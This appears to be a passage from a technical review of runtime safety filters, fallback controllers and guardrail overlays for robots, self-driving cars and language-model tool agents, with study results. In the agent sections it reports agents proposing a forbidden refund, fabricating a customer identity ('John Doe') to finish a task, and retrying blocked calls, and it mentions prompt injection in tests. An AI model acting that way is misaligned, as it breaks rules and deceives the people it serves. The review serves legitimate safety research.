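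Guarding more of the arm sharpened this trade-off. When Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter guarded the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, collisions fell from 31.3% to 25.2%. Safe failures rose by 4.8 points, while safe successes rose by only 1.3. Neither the change in safe successes nor the four-point fall in task success was statistically significant.

### Correcting a movement while the model generates it

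π0.5 outputs actions in batches of ten. AEGIS corrects each action just before the arm carries it out, when the batch is already complete. The model therefore has no chance to adjust the remaining actions, and may go on proposing movements that made sense only from the position it expected to reach.

English and colleagues move the correction into the process that generates the batch. π0.5 uses *flow matching*, a method that starts with random numbers and refines them into a sequence of actions over ten rounds. After each round, the filter does the following:

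1. It adds up the proposed velocities to predict where the gripper will be after each of the ten actions.
2. It tests the barrier condition between every pair of consecutive positions.
3. If any pair fails, it finds the smallest change to the whole batch that makes all of them pass.
4. It gives the changed batch back to the model for the next round.

The model can then fit the rest of the movement to the correction. The filter also sees about half a second ahead, so it can spread a small detour over several actions and avoid a sharp swerve at the end. The team reports these results on the benchmark used for AEGIS:

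| Method | Collision-free | Task success | Task success on long tasks | Mean steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.69% | 50.88% | 35.75% | 278 |
| AEGIS | 77.85% | 68.13% | 43.75% | 262 |
| Filter during generation | 82.81% | 81.62% | 76.75% | 300 |

The gain is largest on the long tasks, where the arm has to pass the obstacles repeatedly. English and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to incorporate each correction. They argue that when movements are corrected only after generation, every encounter with an obstacle pushes the arm further from the situations in the model's training data.

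Two differences in the set-up weaken the comparison. First, the new filter got the exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to estimate them from images. Second, the new filter's episodes seem to have had more time. Hu's team stopped the shorter tasks after 300 steps, but on one of these tasks the new filter's episodes averaged 484 steps, so some of its extra successes may have come after AEGIS would have run out of time. The time difference matters less for the long tasks, where the average of 500 steps is within the original limit of 550, although individual episodes could still have exceeded it.

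Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much exact positions help. In *Your Model Already Knows*, they tested a filter that corrected single actions, as AEGIS does, but took the obstacle's outline from the simulator. On the long tasks with fixed obstacles, success averaged 54.3% with this filter and 52.8% without one. AEGIS, with full movement, had lowered success on those tasks by eight percentage points. So errors in locating the obstacle may account for much of the loss that earlier sections attributed to repeated vetoes. But success with exact positions alone was still far below 76.75%, which suggests that correcting during generation, extra time or both made a real difference. A fair test would give both filters the same positions and time limit.

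Even a half-second view is short. It can show the way round a bottle, but not the way round a long shelf.

### Obstacles misjudged from images

A barrier function protects whatever the filter identifies as the obstacle, at its estimated position. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured the effect of position errors by shifting the ellipsoid away from the real object. The filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions with a shift of 25 millimetres, and 73% with a shift of 50 millimetres. The median error of the image-based estimate was 21 millimetres, so ordinary position errors reduced protection only slightly when the obstacle stood still.

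Movement makes the estimate go out of date. When the object itself moved 50 millimetres and the ellipsoid stayed behind, only 28% of the benefit remained. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system therefore follows points on the object in the camera image and moves the ellipsoid with them. Over six test conditions, five of them with moving hazards, the results were:

| | π0.5 alone | With the tracking filter |
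|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task success | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Safe success | 29.4% | 50.4% |

Collisions also fell in a small test on a physical arm. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. With so few episodes, the fall in completions could easily be due to chance.

#### Telling the target from the obstacles

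The filter also has to identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Park and colleagues found a part of π0.5's network whose activity shows which object the model is approaching, and their filter, KNOWS, treats every other object as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, KNOWS treats the target as an obstacle too, which is cautious but can stop the robot from picking it up.

On tasks that depend on spatial instructions, with moving obstacles, KNOWS lowered task success from 86.5% to 66.5% but raised safe success from 14.5% to 54.5%. Unsafe successes fell from 72% of episodes to 12%, so most of the lost successes were unsafe.

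KNOWS did worse on long tasks. With a fixed obstacle in the arm's path, its safe success rate was 24.0%, compared with 42.5% for the filter that got its single obstacle from the simulator. It also had a higher collision rate, 39.5% compared with 14.0%. Treating more objects as obstacles did not make the robot safer, perhaps because the filter sometimes misidentified an obstacle as the target and stopped keeping the arm away from it.

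#### Filters that take instructions in words

A filter for a home should accept a new rule such as "avoid the wine bottle" without being reprogrammed. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes the rule as text. It uses a neural network, rather than a barrier formula, to estimate how close the robot will come to breaking the rule if it takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as it can. If that is too close, the filter samples other actions and, from those the network rates as safe, picks the one closest to the proposed action.

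The team tested it on 50 scenes per task, once with exact object positions and once with camera images:

| | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |

When the robot moved a block, switching the safety check from exact positions to images lowered task success by 20 points without preventing any more collisions. The rule and the planner were the same, so the loss came from the check. The wiping results were worse, because the filter stopped nearly all the cleaning but did not prevent most of the collisions.

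The filter responded to the wording of the rule. In scenes with one forbidden object and one harmless one, the team deliberately drove the arm towards each. In the block task, the arm touched the harmless object in 74% of attempts and the forbidden one in 26%, so the filter prevented about a quarter of the harmless contacts and missed about a quarter of the forbidden ones. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the arm touched the harmless object in 60% of attempts and the forbidden one in 52%, so the filter barely distinguished between them.

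To train this filter, someone had to define a violation in terms of distances. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether existing vision-language models could identify violations from images, which would allow rules about spills or unstable stacks. They showed eleven models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the violations but cleared 95.2% of the safe images. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the violations but cleared only 35.6% of the safe images, so a filter that used it would raise false alarms on most safe scenes. These results are for single images, and a robot that checks many times a second would have more chances both to catch a violation and to raise a false alarm.

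### Exclusion zones that stay too long

A filter can also block a task by keeping a forbidden zone after the reason for it has gone. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier functions to stop a robot from repeating a failed grasp. If the gripper closes on empty air, the system could mark that place as forbidden and make the arm try somewhere else. But if the gripper missed the mug by six centimetres and the zone has a radius of eight centimetres, the zone covers the mug and the robot can never pick it up.

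Zhang and colleagues warn that a permanent zone for every minor error restricts the robot too much and lowers its normal success rate. They give this as the reason for their design, not as an experimental result. After a first failure, ProbeAct only pushes the arm back and lets the planner try again. It creates a zone only after a second failure in the same area. It removes the zone when the gripper gets close to the true target or the robot has put the object down. It switches the filter off while the robot is grasping or carrying.

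On a benchmark with changes in lighting, camera angle and object layout, ProbeAct raised task success from 69.6% to 74.1%. A breakdown for one group of 2,591 tasks suggests that it also caused some failures. The robot completed 1,643 tasks both with and without ProbeAct, completed 151 only with it, and failed 724 both ways. The remaining 73 were presumably tasks that the robot completed only without ProbeAct. If so, ProbeAct caused about one failure for every two it prevented.

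These zones mark where the robot failed, not where it could do harm, so removing them is safe. A hazard zone should be removed only when there is evidence the hazard is gone, not because the robot is near its goal.

### Safe plans and unsafe movements

Some planners generate a whole path, which a filter can then correct before the robot sets off. *DiRecT* (2026) presents a safe planner based on diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a path step by step. In some of its tests with 12 to 20 robots, rival methods had high task success but could not generate paths that met the constraints, a failure that task success alone does not measure.

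A path can also pass every check and still cross an obstacle between two checked points. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and is checked every tenth of a second travels ten centimetres between checks, and could clip the edge of a bottle in that distance. In *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) give an example with two robots among obstacles, where checks at eight moments miss the collisions between them. Their method, GlobMP, describes the path with polynomial curves, so the squared distance to each obstacle is also a polynomial in time. It can then test whether the robot keeps its distance for the whole movement.

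That closes the gap between checks, but a robot that cuts a corner or overshoots a turn can still hit an obstacle that the planned path avoids. Filters that correct single commands also depend on accurate execution. In KNOWS and in Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, a separate controller turns each approved gripper movement into joint movements, so the arm may not move exactly as the filter assumed.

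When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave their filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, 14.4% of episodes still contained a collision, so errors in interpreting images cannot explain every failure. Possible causes include differences between predicted and actual movement, and collisions involving the elbow or upper arm, which the filter does not guard. A larger safety margin can compensate for tracking errors, but it also blocks narrow routes that the robot could have used safely.

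### When no action is permitted

Around fixed obstacles, a velocity of zero always meets the barrier condition as long as *h* is not negative, because the margin stays the same. There can be no permitted action if the robot is already past a limit. For example, a new camera measurement might show that the bottle is larger than estimated, so that the gripper is too close to the bottle on one side and to a glass on the other. The condition for each object then requires the gripper to move away from it, and no velocity meets both conditions. Moving obstacles can cause the same conflict.

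The filters differ in what they do next. KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter carries out the planner's original action and records the event, which keeps the task going but removes protection when the robot may need it most. Stopping is the better default near fixed objects, but it does not help if a person is moving towards the arm. Heavy or fast machines also cannot stop immediately, so the overlay for a car travelling at 100 km/h needs a complete braking manoeuvre that it has already checked.

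## Replacing the plan with a fallback in automated driving

A car can keep such a manoeuvre ready by running two controllers. The learned planner drives most of the time, while a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the planner's next move looks too dangerous. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. The fallback controller doesn't have to drive well, as long as it can keep the car safe in whatever situation the planner leaves it.

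### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stationary lorry, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line. If the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs 64 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the lorry is that close. If the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs 96 metres. The monitor then has to switch earlier, and may take control from a planner that was about to brake anyway.

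The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can still prevent an accident. This region resembles a shield's winning region but is usually smaller, because it depends on what one particular controller would do, not on the best available actions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how engineers characterise this region limits how good the switching rule can be. The monitor switches too late if they overestimate the region and interrupts the planner unnecessarily if they underestimate it.

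### A safe following distance

On a public road, the recoverable region also depends on other drivers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can never be absolutely safe, because the cars around it could swerve into it. A rule against every such position would keep the car parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore guards only against the worst behaviour that a careful driver could reasonably expect.

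For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

d = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*f² / (2*b*f)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than *b*f.

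Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes, by which time it is moving at 22 m/s. At 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Other assumptions give very different gaps:

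| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², with a response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

When the gap is too small, the rear car must start braking at *b*ᵣ or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. RSS calls this the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse.

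The assumed braking strength affects progress as well as safety. When another driver moves into the lane 40 metres ahead at the same speed, the car has to brake if the assumed strength is 4 m/s², but not if it is 6 m/s². If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane could carry about 1,180 cars an hour at 4 m/s² and 1,760 at 6 m/s².

But the shorter gap is dangerous if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it would hit the stopped car in front at 12.7 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The car therefore needs the extra 20 metres on a wet road, though not on a dry one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, and suggest different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

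*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also covers two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to stop. If each is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² after the same one-second response, they need a gap of 163 metres.

### SafetyNet's fallback layer

A fallback can do more than brake. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, combined a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving with a layer of rules. The layer checks each planned path in three ways:

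- The car must be physically able to follow it, within limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
- It must obey stop signs, red lights and rights of way, and stay on the road.
- It must not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them.

If a path fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold the car's speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer applies the same checks to them and picks the one closest to the planner's original path.

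The team tested the system in simulation, using 25-second scenes from 80 hours of recorded driving:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The fallback also led to more passive driving, which the team defined as falling behind the recorded human driver while travelling more than 5 m/s slower. They considered this a necessary trade-off. The effect on a real trip is hard to judge, because a 25-second scene is too short to show whether a hesitant car would arrive two minutes late or get stuck at a junction.

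The fall in uncomfortable braking is more surprising, since fallbacks often brake hard. A likely reason is that the layer rejects any path with too much jerk, including those where the planner itself brakes hard.

The fallback layer also kept collisions close to zero when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving and was much worse on its own. The layer is therefore useful for testing an immature planner, but a low collision rate with the layer active is a poor measure of how well the planner drives.

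A real car drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about an even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision. The road test shows that the system can drive in a busy city, but it is too short to confirm the simulated collision rate.

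In one simulated failure, the fallback took over too late. The layer approved a path that brought the car close to the dividing line, and an oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed. By the time the layer rejected the planner's next path, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from the other vehicle. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a limit on how close the car could get to the line and to uncertainty about what other drivers would do. A stricter Simplex monitor would also have checked, before approving the first path, whether the fallback could still handle an unexpected move by the oncoming driver.

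### Accounting for the planner's own ability

A safeguard based on the worst case intervenes whenever the situation could become dangerous, even if the planner is already handling it. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tests an alternative that first estimates how well the planner will handle the situation.

Every 0.75 seconds, the safeguard simulates the next nine seconds of traffic up to 1,200 times. It first lets the planner continue and then tries other actions, such as braking or changing lanes. Each step without a collision earns five points, and later steps count for slightly less, so nine safe seconds are worth about 46 points. The safeguard takes over only if another action scores at least one point more than the planner's. If every option is equally risky, it leaves the planner in control, because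 an intervention wouldn't help.

The team compared this adaptive safeguard with worst-case safeguards in simulated motorway traffic full of aggressive drivers. Each row below covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, or roughly 7,200 kilometres in total. Each pair of figures lists the worst-case safeguard first and the adaptive one second.

| Driving policy and emergency actions | Collisions | Hard brakes | Average speed (km/h) |
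|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane; braking only | 61 / 54 | 666 / 420 | 56.2 / 59.3 |
| Stays in lane; braking and steering | 66 / 43 | 687 / 28 | 56.2 / 59.3 |
| Changes lanes; braking and steering | 106 / 78 | 1,227 / 416 | 57.5 / 60.6 |

In the second row, the adaptive safeguard had about a third fewer collisions and almost no hard braking. It still intervened 51 times per 1,000 kilometres, compared with 96 for the worst-case safeguard, but it usually changed lanes instead of braking. Because a nearby driver might have done something extreme, the worst-case safeguard rejected many lane changes, including some that would have avoided a collision.

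With braking only, the difference between 61 and 54 collisions could easily be chance. The fall in hard braking is too large for that.

The test traffic also favoured the adaptive safeguard. Its internal simulations used the same kinds of driver model that controlled the surrounding cars, so it only had to estimate the models' settings. Real drivers would be harder to predict. The driving policies were hand-written formulas, and a learned planner might be harder to simulate because a small change in its input could change its actions.

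### A braking rule that made driving worse

A simple rule can reduce both safety and progress if it raises too many false alarms. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on LMDrive, a driving system that uses a language model to turn camera images, laser scans and written instructions into a path. The rule applied the brakes whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below two seconds.

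A fine-tuned version of LMDrive drove each of 16 simulated routes five times, many at night or in rain or fog. With the rule, average route completion fell from 44.9% to 33.7%. The infraction score, which is 1 for a drive with no violations, also fell, from 0.754 to 0.658. The car kept stopping for false alarms and starting again, until the simulator ended some routes because the car was blocked.

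Time to collision is a poor guide to danger because it ignores how quickly the car can stop. In a slow queue, a car three metres behind another and closing at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, so the rule would trigger hard braking, although at 4 m/s² the car needs only half a metre to lose that speed. On a motorway, two cars travelling five metres apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, so the rule would not trigger, even though the gap is far too small under RSS.

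#### A monitor that never switched

Li and colleagues also built a Simplex monitor for LMDrive. They designed it to switch to a rule-based driver if the planned path didn't match an instruction to turn, or if the car was stuck. The rule-based driver would then keep control for at least a second, so that control didn't flip back and forth. Neither condition occurred in 96 logged drives.

The monitor still affected the driving because it always capped steering at 80% and throttle at 90% of their maximums. This made little difference with LMDrive's ordinary instructions. Giving LMDrive more detailed descriptions of nearby hazards raised its driving score (route completion reduced by penalties for infractions) from 32.49 to 40.45, but the score fell to 35.74 when the monitor was added.

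The team's explanation is that the better-informed planner steered more sharply to avoid hazards, and the cap cut those manoeuvres short. This fits the logs, since the cap was the only way the monitor could change the car's movements. But the two scores' confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the team did not report a run without the cap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A limit that suits one planner may still need retesting after a planner upgrade, even if the monitor has never intervened.

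### Refining the plan before checking it

A planner's original path may be close to a much better one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, therefore improve the path before applying a hard check. Their system, CLRE, works with an existing planner without retraining it:

1. It takes the planner's path for the next three seconds and its predictions of how other road users will move.
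2. It adjusts the path from at least eight different starting points. The adjustments balance progress along the route against closeness to the original path and distance from other vehicles and the road edge.
3. It rejects any version in which the car comes within five centimetres of another road user's predicted position.
4. It follows the best remaining version. If there are none, it follows the centre of the planned route at its current speed.

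A separate radar check limits the car's speed when it is closing on something ahead. The check treats the obstacle as stationary and sets the limit so that the car, responding in 0.4 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², would stop two metres short. With an obstacle 30 metres away, the limit is about 13.5 m/s. The radar can also trigger full braking. These radar safeguards protect the car when the predictions are wrong, and they matter most in step 4, because the backup path does not have to pass the five-centimetre check.

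On 220 simulated routes, CLRE reduced the VAD planner's collisions from 117 to 97, a drop small enough to be chance. But the cars also drove about a fifth further with CLRE, so collisions per kilometre fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62. Average route completion rose from 55.69% to 71.51%. This gain of 15.8 percentage points is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 20 points.

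Much of that improvement probably came from better planning rather than from the safety rules. On one route, VAD planned a path of zero length and stayed at the starting point with the brake on until time ran out. CLRE got the car moving and it finished the route, which a layer that could only veto paths could not have achieved.

With DriveTransformer, a planner that rarely stalled, CLRE cut collisions from 20 to 5 on 11 routes but lowered route completion from 85.40% to 71.14%. The test is small, but it suggests that CLRE's effect on progress depends on how often the original planner gets stuck.

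#### Fewer collisions because the car stopped

The team removed parts of CLRE one at a time and tested each version with VAD on 36 routes:

| Version | Route completion | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.22% | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| No reward for progress | 57.59% | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| No five-centimetre check | 74.39% | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| No radar limit or improved braking | 75.58% | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

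Without the reward for progress, the car's average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s, and collisions fell from ten to two. Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may never reach the part of the route where a conflict would occur, so the drop in collisions does not by itself show that the progress reward made the car reckless.

The figures imply that the car drove about 20% less distance but had 80% fewer collisions. Dividing collisions by distance doesn't fully correct for the dangerous situations the car never reached, just as it doesn't for cars that keep to quiet roads. A fairer comparison would count collisions per conflict the car reached. Slow driving also doesn't always reduce hazards, since the two-second braking rule worsened both progress and infractions.

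The hard check itself seems to have reduced task success very little. Removing it left route completion nearly unchanged and raised collisions from 10 to 17, although these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

That loss is small partly because the check is lenient. For each road user, CLRE checks only the most likely predicted movement. When the team required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so the car would have used its backup about twice as often.

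CLRE is also currently too slow for a real car. VAD takes about 132 milliseconds to plan each step and CLRE adds another 100, but the car needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator pauses until the command is ready, but on the road the delay would add to the response time in the RSS formula. In the example with braking at 4 m/s², an extra 0.1 seconds lengthens the required gap by about 3.3 metres.

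### Fallbacks that keep the trip going

An early correction can make an emergency stop unnecessary. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses two levels of intervention on a small wheeled robot. If the robot is on course to hit something within its stopping distance, the system brakes fully. If the obstacle is further away but within twice that distance, the system adjusts the robot's speed and direction instead. A robot that moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and takes 0.1 seconds to react would start correcting 1.2 metres from an obstacle and brake fully at 0.6 metres.

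Srouji and colleagues report a higher average speed, fewer crashes and less emergency braking than with several other methods. The system assumes that obstacles stand still, so it would need a longer warning in traffic. They also found that looking too far ahead makes the robot overcautious and harder for a person to drive.

Another way to reduce interruptions is to let the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one so that fewer fallbacks are needed.

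Even a well-timed fallback can prevent a vehicle from completing its trip. For example, a delivery van might avoid a collision by taking a motorway exit, then lack the charge to turn back and reach its customer. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing monitors check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. It proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget.

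## What the planner does after a refusal

A car's overlay can brake when it rejects a plan. An overlay for a software agent rarely has such a fallback, so it usually refuses the action and leaves the next step to the language model. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "cancel reservation 3RK2T9". If the overlay blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result.

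*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer asks for a full refund and claims to have booked the flight ten hours ago. The airline's records show an older booking, for a basic-economy ticket without insurance, and the rules forbid a refund. The agent reads the records but proposes the refund anyway, and the overlay blocks it. The agent then explains the rule and, when the customer insists, transfers the case to a human employee. This was the right outcome, so the episode counts as a success.

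The agent could instead have sent the same call again, looked for another route to a refund, or asked the customer for more information. The best response depends on the reason for the block. If the agent hasn't yet checked the customer's identity, it can solve the problem by asking for an email address, but not by repeating the call. If no permitted action can meet the request, the agent should decline it or pass it to a person.

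### The wording of the refusal

The simplest overlay ends the run at the first violation. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares this with returning feedback to the agent, in tests that included prompt injection (text planted in a document or web page to take control of an agent). Ending the run made the agent much safer but noticeably reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed, because a planted instruction could end the run before the agent finished the user's original request. With feedback, agents became safer and completed more harmless tasks.

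Designs that return feedback create a block-and-revise loop, in which the agent proposes a call, the overlay refuses it with a reason, and the agent tries again. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the message after a block lets the agent either decline in plain text, if nothing would make the action safe, or propose a new call, which the overlay checks again. By design, the message leaves the agent to judge how serious the problem is.

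*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured the effect of adding feedback to a denial. Agents that received only a denial often retried blocked actions. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts at each. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions, or about 1.4 attempts. Across five models, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719.

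Feedback also helped agents meet the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation, and then repeat the call successfully. They did this for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Both figures are low, although some denied actions presumably had no permitted version. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Feedback therefore reduces wasted calls, but it is not clear that it helps agents finish many more tasks.

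The wording of a refusal also matters when the agent should give up. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that refused to return results for unanswerable questions. Two agents, one using Haiku and one using Qwen3-8B, declined to answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. An empty list of results worked as well as the bare refusal. A third agent, Search-R1, declined less than 1% of the time. It searched more after a refusal, and in 72% of the episodes where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned.

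A firm instruction to stop would be the wrong message for an agent that only needs the customer's email address. An overlay can tailor its message only if it identifies which requirement is missing, rather than just detecting that something is wrong.

#### Keeping the failed call in the conversation

A language model normally receives the whole conversation at every turn, including earlier calls that failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) varies what the model sees after an error. Some versions keep the failed call and add a sentence of guidance, while another replaces the call with a user message containing the guidance. The researchers selected this last version in their first experiment.

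Dantas and colleagues suggest why a refusal in the conversation might cause further trouble. Training data may contain few conversations with refusals, so a block would put the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make mistakes. Each mistake would make the situation even less familiar. If a model makes mistakes on a share ε of its steps and they don't affect each other, it will make about *T*ε mistakes over *T* steps. In the worst case, where mistakes lead to more mistakes, the number can grow in proportion to *T*²ε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, those expressions give 0.2 and 4. None of the studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed tests this explanation.

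### The Verifier Tax study

Sah and colleagues tested block-and-revise loops on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a database. An episode succeeds if the database ends in the correct state.

The team ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 episodes. In the first set-up, tool calls ran unchecked. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and then checked its own proposals as a verifier. The verifier had general instructions in both, and in one it also had the company's rules.

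| Task success / safe success | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules | Text processed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 21.5% / 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 2.0 times |

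The last column compares the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) with the number used in the unchecked set-up. The researchers call the extra tokens the verifier tax. Some of them are used in the planning step, which the unchecked agent didn't have.

Verifiers intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, but safe success stayed near or below 5%. It was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any of the eight comparisons. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, it rose from one episode in 150 to seven or eight. Task success hardly changed. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. They rate the finding's certainty as very low, and nobody has replicated it.

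#### Why so few successes counted as safe

Most of the recorded violations involved made-up or unverified identifiers. In one retail episode without a verifier, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted it, and the agent completed the task. The team's audit found violations of this general type in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

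The verifier would probably have let that call through. Its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, because otherwise the agent could never identify anyone. Sah and colleagues propose a rule that checks whether the customer actually supplied the name, which would have blocked the call.

The 94.1% interception rate comes from the same model and retail tasks, but it can hardly refer to the same violations. If 93.7% of the 1,035 retail episodes contained a violation, then at least 620 episodes with a verifier did. If the verifiers had caught 94.1% of these violations, they would have blocked about 16 for each one that got through, or roughly 10,000 in total. But across the whole study, they made about 2,400 series of rejections, and more than 95% of those contained only one rejection. The interception rate therefore seems to cover only the kinds of violation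 that the verifiers checked for.

The audit may also have been too strict. The refund episode at the start of this section came from GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, with a verifier that had the rules. The researchers present it as a safe and successful recovery, yet report no safe successes for that combination. Either the episode comes from a run outside the main results or the audit marked it as a violation.

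#### Recovery after a rejection

The team reports that few agents recovered from a rejection. For GPT-OSS-20B with the rule-based verifier, 17.4% of retail episodes with a rejection under the company's policy still succeeded. But the same set-up succeeded in only 21.5% of all retail episodes, so the low recovery rate is unsurprising.

Across both verifier set-ups, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% with rejections only, 13.1% with tool errors only, and 7.7% with both. Success was only slightly lower with rejections alone, but much lower with both. Harder tasks may lead to more rejections and more errors, so these differences don't prove that the rejections caused the failures.

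The check was not a hard constraint, since the agent's last proposal went through after three rejections in one turn. This hardly affected the results, because only 28 episodes reached the limit and only one of them succeeded. In those episodes, the verifier returned the same reason each time and the agent kept making the same mistake, so more retries would probably not have helped.

### Gates that raised task success

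A language model that checks its own proposals is a weak version of a rule layer. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used ordinary code instead of a language model. Each check, which they call a gate, reads the proposed tool call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. A gate always gives the same answer for the same input.

Four gates, tested on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, stopped the agent from cancelling ineligible tickets, charging the wrong amount for bags, changing the number of passengers, and editing records it hadn't read. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 episodes per condition. A second experiment, with new random seeds and three times as many episodes, gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

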